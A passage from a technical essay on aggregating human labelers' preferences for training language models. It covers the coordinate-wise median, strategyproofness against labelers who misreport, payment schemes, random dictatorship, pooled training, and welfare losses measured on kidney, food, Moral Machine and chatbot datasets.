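A lottery shows that this matters. The designer draws a labeler at random and offers them two options. The first gives them a reply of their choosing with probability 3/4 and a random reply otherwise. The second is a fair coin toss between two replies of their choosing. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a truthful report gets the labeler the option they prefer from a fixed menu. In the proof's hard case, all labelers have different favorites but the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Each of them would take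 the coin toss, so the shared second choice comes up half the time. The method therefore gets at least half of the best possible welfare, whereas the proof implies about $1/k$. A different hard case might restore the bound.

The hyperrectangle assumption avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by limiting the preferences labelers can have. In the election, raising the probability of one reply leaves less for the others. On a hyperrectangle, the designer decides separately whether to have more or less of each feature, and majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options. Linear utilities also restrict the labelers' rankings. With two features and no ties, they allow only eight of the 24 possible orderings of the four corner policies.

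This gets rid of the dictator, but it doesn't recover the welfare that the median loses. Suppose bluntness is the only feature the method decides, and the other labelers' reports are fixed. A labeler with a positive weight wants as much bluntness as possible, whether the weight is 0.5 or 5. If reporting 5 led to more bluntness than reporting 0.5, a labeler with weight 0.5 would report 5. So a strategyproof method has to treat all positive weights alike and all negative weights alike.

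Any such method must therefore choose the same level of bluntness when labeler 3's weight is 5 as when it is 0.5, although the best policy is blunt in one case and gentle in the other. A level of 1/3 minimizes the larger of the two losses, making both 0.67. Without payments or some other feature to trade against, a strategyproof method can't consider how strongly labelers feel about bluntness.

### From Moulin's median to the sign argument

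In 1980, Hervé Moulin studied the median's resistance to manipulation when voters choose a point on a line. Each voter has an ideal point and likes other points less the farther they are from it in either direction. If the rule selects the median of the reported ideal points, a voter whose ideal is on one side of the median can move it only by reporting a point on the other side. That moves the outcome farther from the voter's ideal, so nobody gains by lying.

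The coordinate-wise median applies this rule to each feature separately. On a box, each labeler's ideal level of a feature is one end of its range. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, the median of these ideals is the end that the majority prefers, and the median objective selects the same end.

The median is therefore strategyproof when labelers report their weights directly. Suppose a labeler has a positive weight on some feature. If the median weight is also positive, the policy already has as much of the feature as possible, so the labeler has nothing to gain by misreporting. If the median is negative, more than half the labelers reported negative weights, and this labeler isn't one of them, so the median stays negative whatever this labeler reports. The same argument works for a negative weight with the signs reversed. Misreporting several weights at once doesn't help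 either, because utility is a sum over features and the designer sets each one separately.

The proof fails for an even number of labelers if the median averages the two middle values. With two labelers at −1 and 5, the first can move the median from 2 to −2.5 by reporting −10. Kleine Buening and colleagues overlook this case when they assume that if the median and a labeler's weight have opposite signs, the median must be another labeler's weight. Always taking the lower middle value, or always taking the upper one, fixes the problem.

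Trade-offs between features also give labelers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three labelers have weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 6), and the available feature expectations form a disk of radius 1. The median is (2, 1), and optimizing for it gives the first labeler a utility of 1.34. If this labeler doubles both weights, the median becomes (2, 2), and their utility rises to 1.41, the highest possible on the disk.

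Strategyproofness doesn't rule out collusion. Labelers A, B and C each want a different chatbot habit, and each gets a utility of −0.8 from the median's policy. If A and B agree to support each other's habits, both habits pass, and A and B each get 1. C's utility falls to −1.2, but average welfare rises from −0.8 to 0.27. The agreement is fragile because A and B would each gain by secretly breaking it.

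### When the designer has to estimate the weights

In practice, the designer may misread an honest labeler's preferences. Suppose a labeler has a weight of −0.15 on bluntness and casts the deciding vote because the others are evenly split. The labeler judges 100 pairs that differ by one unit of bluntness, and the designer takes the median of the estimates without pessimism. The estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.2, so it has the wrong sign about 23% of the time. Each such error leaves the labeler 0.3 worse off. The labeler can nearly eliminate this risk by always choosing the gentler reply, for an average gain of about 0.07.

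This is about the most any labeler could gain this way. A labeler with a larger weight would lose more from an error but is much less likely to suffer one. With 10,000 comparisons, the largest possible gain is about 0.007.

Theorem 4.1 of Kleine Buening and colleagues gives a bound with the same dependence on $n$ for their pessimistic algorithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains at most

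$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

by misreporting. They call a method $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if no labeler can gain more than $\varepsilon$, so their algorithm is approximately strategyproof.

The factor $\kappa_i$ is the labeler's coverage of the worst-covered policy. The bound on average welfare needed coverage of only the best policy, but strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other labelers report, and their reports could lead to almost any policy. The factor is 3.33 for the 90/10 mix of accuracy and bluntness pairs, and 14.1 for labelers P, Q and R, whose comparisons provide little information about a short reply with many sources. The researchers say in a remark that coverage of the policy that honest reports produce is enough if each labeler expects the others to be honest.

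One step of the proof mistakenly assumes that the policy chosen from labeler $i$'s honest answers has a higher worst-case value for labeler $i$ than the policy the algorithm would choose if it knew $i$'s weights exactly. But the algorithm maximizes the worst-case median, not any one labeler's worst-case value.

Suppose labeler $i$ has weights (1, 1) on sources and length, saw the same kind of pairs as P, Q and R, and has a radius of 0.2. The other two labelers have known weights of −5 and 5 on sources, and both have 5 on length. Labeler $i$'s weight on sources is therefore decisive, but its plausible range is −0.42 to 2.42, so the algorithm chooses the policy (0, 1). If it knew the weights, it would choose (1, 1). For labeler $i$, the worst-case value is −0.42 under (0, 1) and 1.8 under (1, 1). By overstating their weight on sources, labeler $i$ gets (1, 1) and raises their utility from 1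 to 2.

The conclusion survives, with a somewhat larger bound, for the version of the algorithm that gives each weight its own interval. When the intervals contain the true weights, misreporting on feature $j$ can help only if the honest interval reaches zero. The true weight is then at most $2f\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}$ in size, and changing the feature from one extreme to the other gains the labeler at most twice that. If features run from −1 to 1, the total gain is at most

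$$4f\sum_{j=1}^d\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}} \le 4\sqrt d\,f\,\kappa_i.$$

Labelers can still gain a little by exaggerating, but according to Proposition 4.3, the bound on average welfare for honest labelers also holds when everyone uses a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good for a labeler as any other, whatever the other labelers do. According to the proof, such a strategy may exaggerate the size of a weight but never reverses its sign. The proof also includes the claim that exaggeration can't increase the suboptimality gap, because it only makes the labelers' signs clearer.

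That claim fails when the majority's sign differs from the average's. With the two gentle labelers, the blunt one and a radius of 0.5, the interval version chooses (1, 0) when everyone answers honestly, which gives an average welfare of 1. If labelers 1 and 2 both exaggerate, the majority's estimated sign on bluntness becomes clearly negative and the algorithm chooses (1, −1), which gives an average welfare of 0. When all labelers exaggerate enough, every sign is clear and the algorithm takes a majority vote on each feature, which removes the estimation loss but leaves the full aggregation loss.

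### Paying for influence

Payments can make honesty optimal while still maximizing average welfare. The standard scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, chooses the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each person the amount by which their presence lowers the others' total. With the two gentle labelers and the blunt one, it selects the blunt policy. Labeler 3 pays 4, because labelers 1 and 2 would have a total of 4 under the gentle policy but get 0 under the blunt one. Labeler 3 still benefits, since the blunt policy is worth 10 more to them than the gentle one. If labeler 1 reports −10 for the blunt policy to get the gentle one, the other two labelers' total falls from 6 to −2, so labeler 1 would have to pay 8 for a gain of 2.

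Park and colleagues design a scheme of this kind for labelers who state probabilities. In their example, one labeler gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. The designer takes the lowest probability reported for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the first answer 1/3. The dissenting labeler can raise this to 0.6 by reporting 13/15 instead of 0.6. The scheme charges each labeler according to how far they move the combined opinion away from the others' opinions. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and the combined opinion minimizes the total distance from everyone's true opinion.

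Labelers are normally paid for their work, so charging them is awkward. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax them, or that a company could use negative payments. A company could presumably also pay labelers a fixed fee large enough to cover the charges, since a fee that doesn't depend on their answers doesn't affect their incentives. A more basic problem is that the scheme measures preferences in money. This puts everyone on a common scale, which comparisons can't do, but it gives more influence to people who can afford to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and developed the median algorithm partly to avoid them.

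Other payment schemes are meant to elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions the Bayesian truth serum and output agreement. Output agreement pays people for matching others' answers. This could discourage carelessness, but it would also give labeler 3 a reason to hide a preference that most labelers don't share.

### A median that doesn't produce honesty

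Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the median. In each of the $T$ rounds in their model, labelers state the probability that one reply is better than another, and the system combines their answers. It then learns from customers which reply was better. Hao and Duan prove that taking the median is not truthful and that its regret grows linearly in $T$. Averaging with equal weights also has linear regret.

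Regret here is the system's total squared error in predicting the customers' preferences, minus that of the most accurate labeler in hindsight. The benchmark is therefore a single labeler, not the policy with the highest average welfare. Hao and Duan assume that each comparison has a correct answer, so a labeler with unusual tastes counts as inaccurate.

The labelers also have a different goal, which is to maximize their own weight in the system. Under the median, each of them therefore wants their own answer to be the one selected. Hao and Duan argue that the answers then converge on an arbitrary common value. Labelers who care about the policy have no such incentive, because they don't mind whose answer is the median.

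Their own method multiplies a labeler's weight after each round by $1-\alpha\ell$, where $\ell$ is the labeler's average squared error and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Honesty is optimal because of a property of squared error. A labeler who believes that the first reply is better with probability $q$ and reports $x$ expects an error of

$$q(1-x)^2+(1-q)x^2,$$

which is smallest at $x=q$. The regret then grows only like $\sqrt T$. However, the labelers in the model maximize their absolute weight, while their influence depends on their share of the total. The simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they don't show whether real labelers would respond in this way.

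### Do labelers have the knowledge and the motive?

Many paid labelers have little reason to push a policy toward their own tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about hard cases, and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened candidates partly by how often the candidates agreed with them, with 75% as a soft cutoff. A labeler who wants to keep such a job has reason to predict what the employer wants. The resulting weights describe how labelers interpret the instructions, so neither the average nor the median of those weights measures the labelers' welfare.

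Labelers may also not know how the designer will use their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that annotators are strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", a significant condition. The attack in Proposition 3.4 requires detailed knowledge of the other labelers' weights and the available policies. Simple exaggeration requires much less knowledge, and people may do it without thinking of it as manipulation. Hao and Duan give the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

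Low effort is probably a more common problem among paid workers than strategic voting. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models annotators who choose how much effort to put in and whether to answer truthfully. The median protects against a few careless labelers, but not when carelessness is widespread and biased in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority's classification changed for 18.6% of prompts. A method robust to strategic labelers could still get these cases wrong.

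The strategic model fits users and activists better, since they are affected by the policy or want to change its output. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible for ordinary anonymous users. Anonymity also undermines the median, which is strategyproof only if each person submits one set of comparisons. If labeler 3 opens two extra accounts, the five reported weights on bluntness are −1, −1, 5, 5 and 5, so the median is 5 and the policy becomes blunt.

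## Query-by-query voting and the average on real preference data

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof only if the designer can set each feature without affecting the others, and few real policies allow that. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by holding votes on queries instead of features. They also fit preference models to real people's choices in four datasets and measure how much average welfare one strategyproof rule loses.

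### The impact of a model

A query here is a choice between two given replies to a prompt. Let $x_q$ be the difference between the two replies' features on query $q$, and let $p_q$ be the probability that the model picks the first reply. The model's impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(p_q-\tfrac12)\,x_q\big].$$

This equals the policy's feature expectation minus that of a policy that tosses a coin on every query. Labeler $i$ therefore gains $\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle$ relative to the coin toss, and the average gain is $\langle\theta_{\text{avg}},\psi\rangle$. Welfare is linear in the impact, although it is nonlinear in the model's weights because $p_q$ depends on them through the logistic curve. Picking the reply with the higher average utility on every query maximizes average welfare.

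A model that samples its answers from the logistic curve only approaches this optimum. If a query's two replies differ by one unit of bluntness, the average utility difference for the two gentle labelers and the blunt one is 1, so a model with the average weights picks the blunter reply 73% of the time. This gives 46% of the possible gain over a coin toss. Multiplying the model's weights by five raises that share to 99%.

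### A vote on every query

In voting by issues, each labeler votes for the reply they prefer on each query, and a rule turns the votes into the probability $p_q$. An extra vote for a reply must never lower its probability, and a reply that gets every vote must win with probability 1. Simple majority is one such rule. With an odd number of labelers and no ties, its choice matches the sign of the median utility difference.

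Honest voting is optimal under any of these rules. Labeler $i$'s gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(p_q-\tfrac12)\,\langle\theta_i,x_q\rangle\big],$$

and the labeler affects each term only through their vote on that query. If they prefer the first reply, the term rises with $p_q$, and voting for the first reply can only raise $p_q$. Exaggeration doesn't help because a vote has no size.

This argument doesn't need the hyperrectangle assumption, because a designer can change the answer to one query without changing the others, even if the two features of a reply are hard to separate. The votes also don't depend on how the designer describes the replies, since any invertible linear change of features leaves each labeler's utilities the same. The coordinate-wise median can depend on that description.

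The majority's answers may be too inconsistent for any one set of weights to reproduce. Labelers A, B and C, for example, each want a different chatbot habit and mildly dislike the other two. Suppose four kinds of query are equally common. In three of them, the labelers choose between a reply with one particular habit and a reply without it. In the fourth, they choose between a reply with all three habits and a reply with none. The majority votes against each habit separately, but everyone votes for all three together. No linear reward gives these answers, because it would need a negative weight on each habit, and three negative weights can't add up to a positive number.

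A single model can still match the majority's welfare effects. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for every impact strictly inside the achievable set, some set of weights produces it. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every labeler. In the example, the majority's decisions cancel out, so their impact is zero and a model that decides every query by coin toss does just as well.

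All three labelers would prefer a model that always includes the habits, since each would gain 0.4. This doesn't violate the paper's unanimity condition, which covers only labelers with identical preferences. If every query offered all the habits or none, the majority would choose the policy that all three prefer, so the result depends on how the queries bundle features.

The restriction to two replies per query also matters. With three or more, majority votes can cycle, and a labeler may gain by voting for their second choice to keep their third from winning. A language model that writes its own replies chooses among far more than the two in the theorem.

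### Drawing a labeler at random

Another way to settle a query is to draw a labeler at random and pick the reply they prefer. Doing this for every query gives the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, which draws one labeler and follows their preferences throughout. The probability of each reply is its share of the vote, weighted by each labeler's chance of being drawn. An extra vote never lowers that share, so random dictatorship is a form of voting by issues and is strategyproof.

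The designer doesn't have to run a lottery when the product is in use, because a single model can match the lottery's impact exactly, or as closely as desired if that impact lies on the edge of the achievable set. For example, when two replies differ by one unit of bluntness, a model with a weight of −0.69 on bluntness picks the blunter one a third of the time, as would a labeler drawn at random from the three.

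This depends on having only two replies per query. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies random dictatorship over longer lists of options and shows that pooled comparisons aren't enough to determine its outcome. For example, suppose half the population ranks three replies $a$, $b$, $c$ and the other half ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$. Every pair is tied, and a random dictator picks $a$ or $c$. If the rankings are instead $b$, $a$, $c$ and $c$, $a$, $b$, every pair is still tied, but a random dictator picks $b$ or $c$.

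Random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare. Suppose two labelers have weights (1.1, 0.4) and (−0.9, −0.6), and each query involves only one feature. The first labeler always wants more of the feature and the second always wants less, so drawing one of them at random achieves nothing on average. But their average weights are (0.1, −0.1), so more of the first feature and less of the second would raise average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every random dictatorship has cases like this, and that the ratio of the best welfare to the rule's welfare can be arbitrarily large.

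The absolute loss in the example is small because the labelers' strong preferences nearly cancel. The researchers also bound the absolute loss by the average distance between the labelers' weights and the average weights, multiplied by the greatest distance between two achievable impacts. The median's aggregation loss has a similar bound that uses the standard deviation of the weights. In both cases, labelers who want nearly the same thing lose little under a strategyproof rule.

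### Pooled training as a random labeler

Pooled training has the same impact as drawing a random labeler for each query and asking for one noisy answer. Let $\bar p_q$ be the share of answers that favor the first reply and $\hat\theta$ the pooled weights. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\big(\bar p_q-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,x_q\rangle)\big)\,x_q\big]=0.$$

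The model picks the first reply with probability $\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,x_q\rangle)$, so replacing this probability with $\bar p_q$ leaves the impact unchanged. This result requires the same mix of queries in training and in use, no penalty on the size of the weights, and a model that samples its replies with the fitted probabilities rather than always picking the one with the higher reward.

For the two gentle labelers and the blunt one, the rules compare as follows on a query that differs by one unit of bluntness.

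| Rule | Probability of the blunter reply | Average gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize average welfare | 1 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote | 0 | −0.50 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Pooled training with sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Pooled training does slightly better than random dictatorship because the gentle labelers sometimes pick the blunter reply, which raises its probability. If all three labelers always pick the reply they prefer, that probability falls to a third, and pooled training becomes equivalent to random dictatorship.

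Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this happens whenever labelers' answers become perfectly decisive and every labeler is equally likely to answer any given query. In that limit, pooled training is strategyproof because labelers cannot exaggerate answers that are already perfectly decisive. With noisier answers, a labeler always gains by overstating their weights.

A designer who knows which labeler gave each answer can correct pooled training by reweighting the answers. Labeler 3's answers would need about 64% of the weight for the trained model to pick the blunter reply 73% of the time, as a model with the average weights would. But the designer needs estimates of the labelers' preferences to choose that weight, and could average those estimates instead.

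### Four datasets

The data come from four kinds of choice:

- **Kidney allocation.** People chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Five features described each patient, including years spent waiting and the number of life years gained.
- **Food distribution.** Nineteen stakeholders in 412 Food Rescue, a food donation program, each made 45 choices between possible recipients. The seven features included distance and poverty.
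- **Moral Machine.** People answered trolley problems, choosing between two groups made up of 20 types of character, such as children, doctors and dogs.
- **Community Alignment.** More than 3,000 people in five countries made over 200,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. The researchers kept the 2,387 who had given at least 20 answers.

The chatbot replies had no ready-made features, so the researchers used a language model with fixed weights to turn each reply into a long list of numbers. They then projected the differences between replies onto 15 interpretable dimensions. For all four datasets, they fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, then treated each person's fitted weights as true and the observed queries as those the system would face in use.

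The strategyproof rule in the table is random dictatorship, with each person equally likely to be the dictator. The table gives the share of the best average welfare that this rule loses. The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people who prefer each option, averaged over queries, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to a typical split of 80 to 20. Held-out accuracy is how often a person's fitted weights correctly predict choices left out of the fit.

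| Dataset | Held-out accuracy | Majority margin | Average welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss falls as the majority margin rises, and much of this relationship is arithmetic. Let $\Delta_q=\langle\theta_{\text{avg}},x_q\rangle$ be the average utility difference on a query, and let $m_q$ be the share of people who prefer the option with the higher average utility, minus the share who prefer the other. The share of the best welfare that random dictatorship keeps is then exactly

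$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[|\Delta_q|\,m_q\big]}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[|\Delta_q|\big]},$$

which is an average margin that gives more weight to queries with more at stake. For Community Alignment it is 0.74, compared with an unweighted margin of 0.60. In all four datasets the weighted figure is higher by 0.14 to 0.18, so people agree more when the average utility difference is large. This is reassuring, because a passionate minority facing a mild majority would push the weighted figure down.

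We can infer only a little about majority voting from these losses. If the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility on every query, majority voting loses nothing, while random dictatorship still loses welfare whenever it draws someone from the minority. On a query where the majority prefers the option with the lower average utility, random dictatorship loses more than half of what majority voting loses. Majority voting's total loss is therefore less than twice the figure in the table, or between 0 and 52% for Community Alignment. It is probably nearer 0, because the high-stakes votes are so lopsided.

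### Direction and strength of preference

Wojtowicz and colleagues report that people in the kidney and food datasets mostly agree on whether more of a feature is good but differ on how much it matters. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, many features have large numbers of people on each side. The researchers use this pattern to explain why random dictatorship loses only a limited share of welfare.

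But the pattern doesn't explain the order of the losses. Food distribution has a larger loss than Community Alignment, even though the food distribution stakeholders mostly agree on direction. This is probably because queries involve trade-offs. Two people with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both want more of each feature, but they can vote differently when one option has more of the first feature and the other has more of the second.

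With such trade-offs, the coordinate-wise median could lose welfare even when all labelers agree on the sign of every feature. The hyperrectangle assumption rules out this loss.

Some of the measured disagreement is also estimation error. In the kidney dataset, 23% of comparisons repeated a question the same person had already answered, and people changed their answer 6.9% of the time. The linear model predicts 89.9% of the repeated choices, close to the 93.1% that the researchers give as the limit for any model. The Moral Machine fits are much worse, with an average log loss of 1.005 on held-out choices, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every option a probability of one half. Errors in individual weights add spurious votes to both sides but partly cancel in the average, so the 41.8% loss probably overstates the true loss.

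The researchers tested whether linear utilities were too simple by adding the square of each feature. The squared features clearly improved prediction only for kidney allocation. Even there, a model that maximized average welfare under linear utilities lost only 1.1% of welfare when evaluated under quadratic ones. The loss was at most 4.0% in the other datasets.

The benchmark's reliance on the fitted scale of each person's weights is a harder problem, because that scale reflects how consistently they answered as well as how strongly they feel. The fits also include a penalty that shrinks weights toward zero, especially for people who gave fewer answers. The votes are less sensitive to scale because they use only the signs of utility differences, but any flaw in the average also affects "average welfare lost".

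Using 15 dimensions for chatbot replies could also affect the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this number as a convenience and don't claim that it is enough in practice. If the projection leaves out something on which people disagree, the measured loss won't account for it.

This study did not compute the coordinate-wise median. The March 2025 version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper has no experiments, and the abstract of the NeurIPS version mentions only theoretical results. The median's welfare would be useful to know and easy to compute from the fitted weights for Community Alignment. However, those queries don't satisfy the hyperrectangle assumption, so the median would not be guaranteed to be strategyproof.

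### Who loses, and how to limit it

A policy can have high average welfare and still leave some people worse off than a coin toss would. In Community Alignment, the policy with the highest average welfare did this, as did pooled training and random dictatorship. Across the four datasets, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly of the three when choices were nearly deterministic.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximizing average welfare subject to a minimum for each person. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In Community Alignment, this removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it further. Most of this loss came from a few annotators whose minimums were hard to meet.

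If every labeler must get a utility of at least 0, the average's policy just passes with the two gentle labelers and the blunt one, because the lowest utility it gives anyone is 0. The median's policy fails because it gives labeler 3 a utility of −4. This requirement therefore protects the outvoted labeler from the median, but it isn't strategyproof, because a labeler can exaggerate a loss to get extra weight.

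Setting such minimums requires estimates of how strongly people feel. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use only each person's ranking of a sample of outputs. They start from an existing policy and look for a new one that stochastically dominates it for everyone. This means each person's expected reward is at least as high as before under every reward function that fits their ranking. Average welfare then can't fall, nor can any other welfare measure that never decreases when individuals become better off.

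The method shifts probability from one output to another only if every ranker ranks the second at least as high as the first. It goes through the rankers in random order, and for each one it moves probability to that ranker's favorite output from outputs that all the rankers place below it. The policy is then trained on these target probabilities with reinforcement learning.

Suppose the original chatbot is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, and blunt or gentle. The rule allows a shift from each inaccurate reply to the accurate reply with the same bluntness, which raises all three labelers' utility from 0 to 1. Average welfare is then 1, halfway between 0 under the median and 2 under the average. The rule forbids shifting further between the accurate blunt reply and the accurate gentle one because that would hurt at least one labeler.

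Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method in Point Bot, a simulated task in which a robot moves to a goal. Both simulated rankers preferred short routes, but only one also preferred routes that avoided certain regions. The researchers compared the method with a policy trained on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards and with self-play preference optimization, which compares the policy's outputs with one another. Improvements are measured in standard deviations of the original policy's reward.

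| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only the new method helped both rankers, but self-play did better on the equal mixture. The researchers also counted how many of 100 new routes they could pair with 100 old ones so that a ranker preferred the new route in every pair. With the new method, the count was 100 for one ranker and 98.8 for the other. With self-play, the counts were 100 and 41.

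A rule that requires everyone's agreement is easy to satisfy with only two simulated rankers. If each person independently had an 80% chance of preferring one output over another, ten people would all prefer it only 11% of the time, and a hundred people almost never would. With a group as large as the Community Alignment annotators, the rule might allow hardly any changes.
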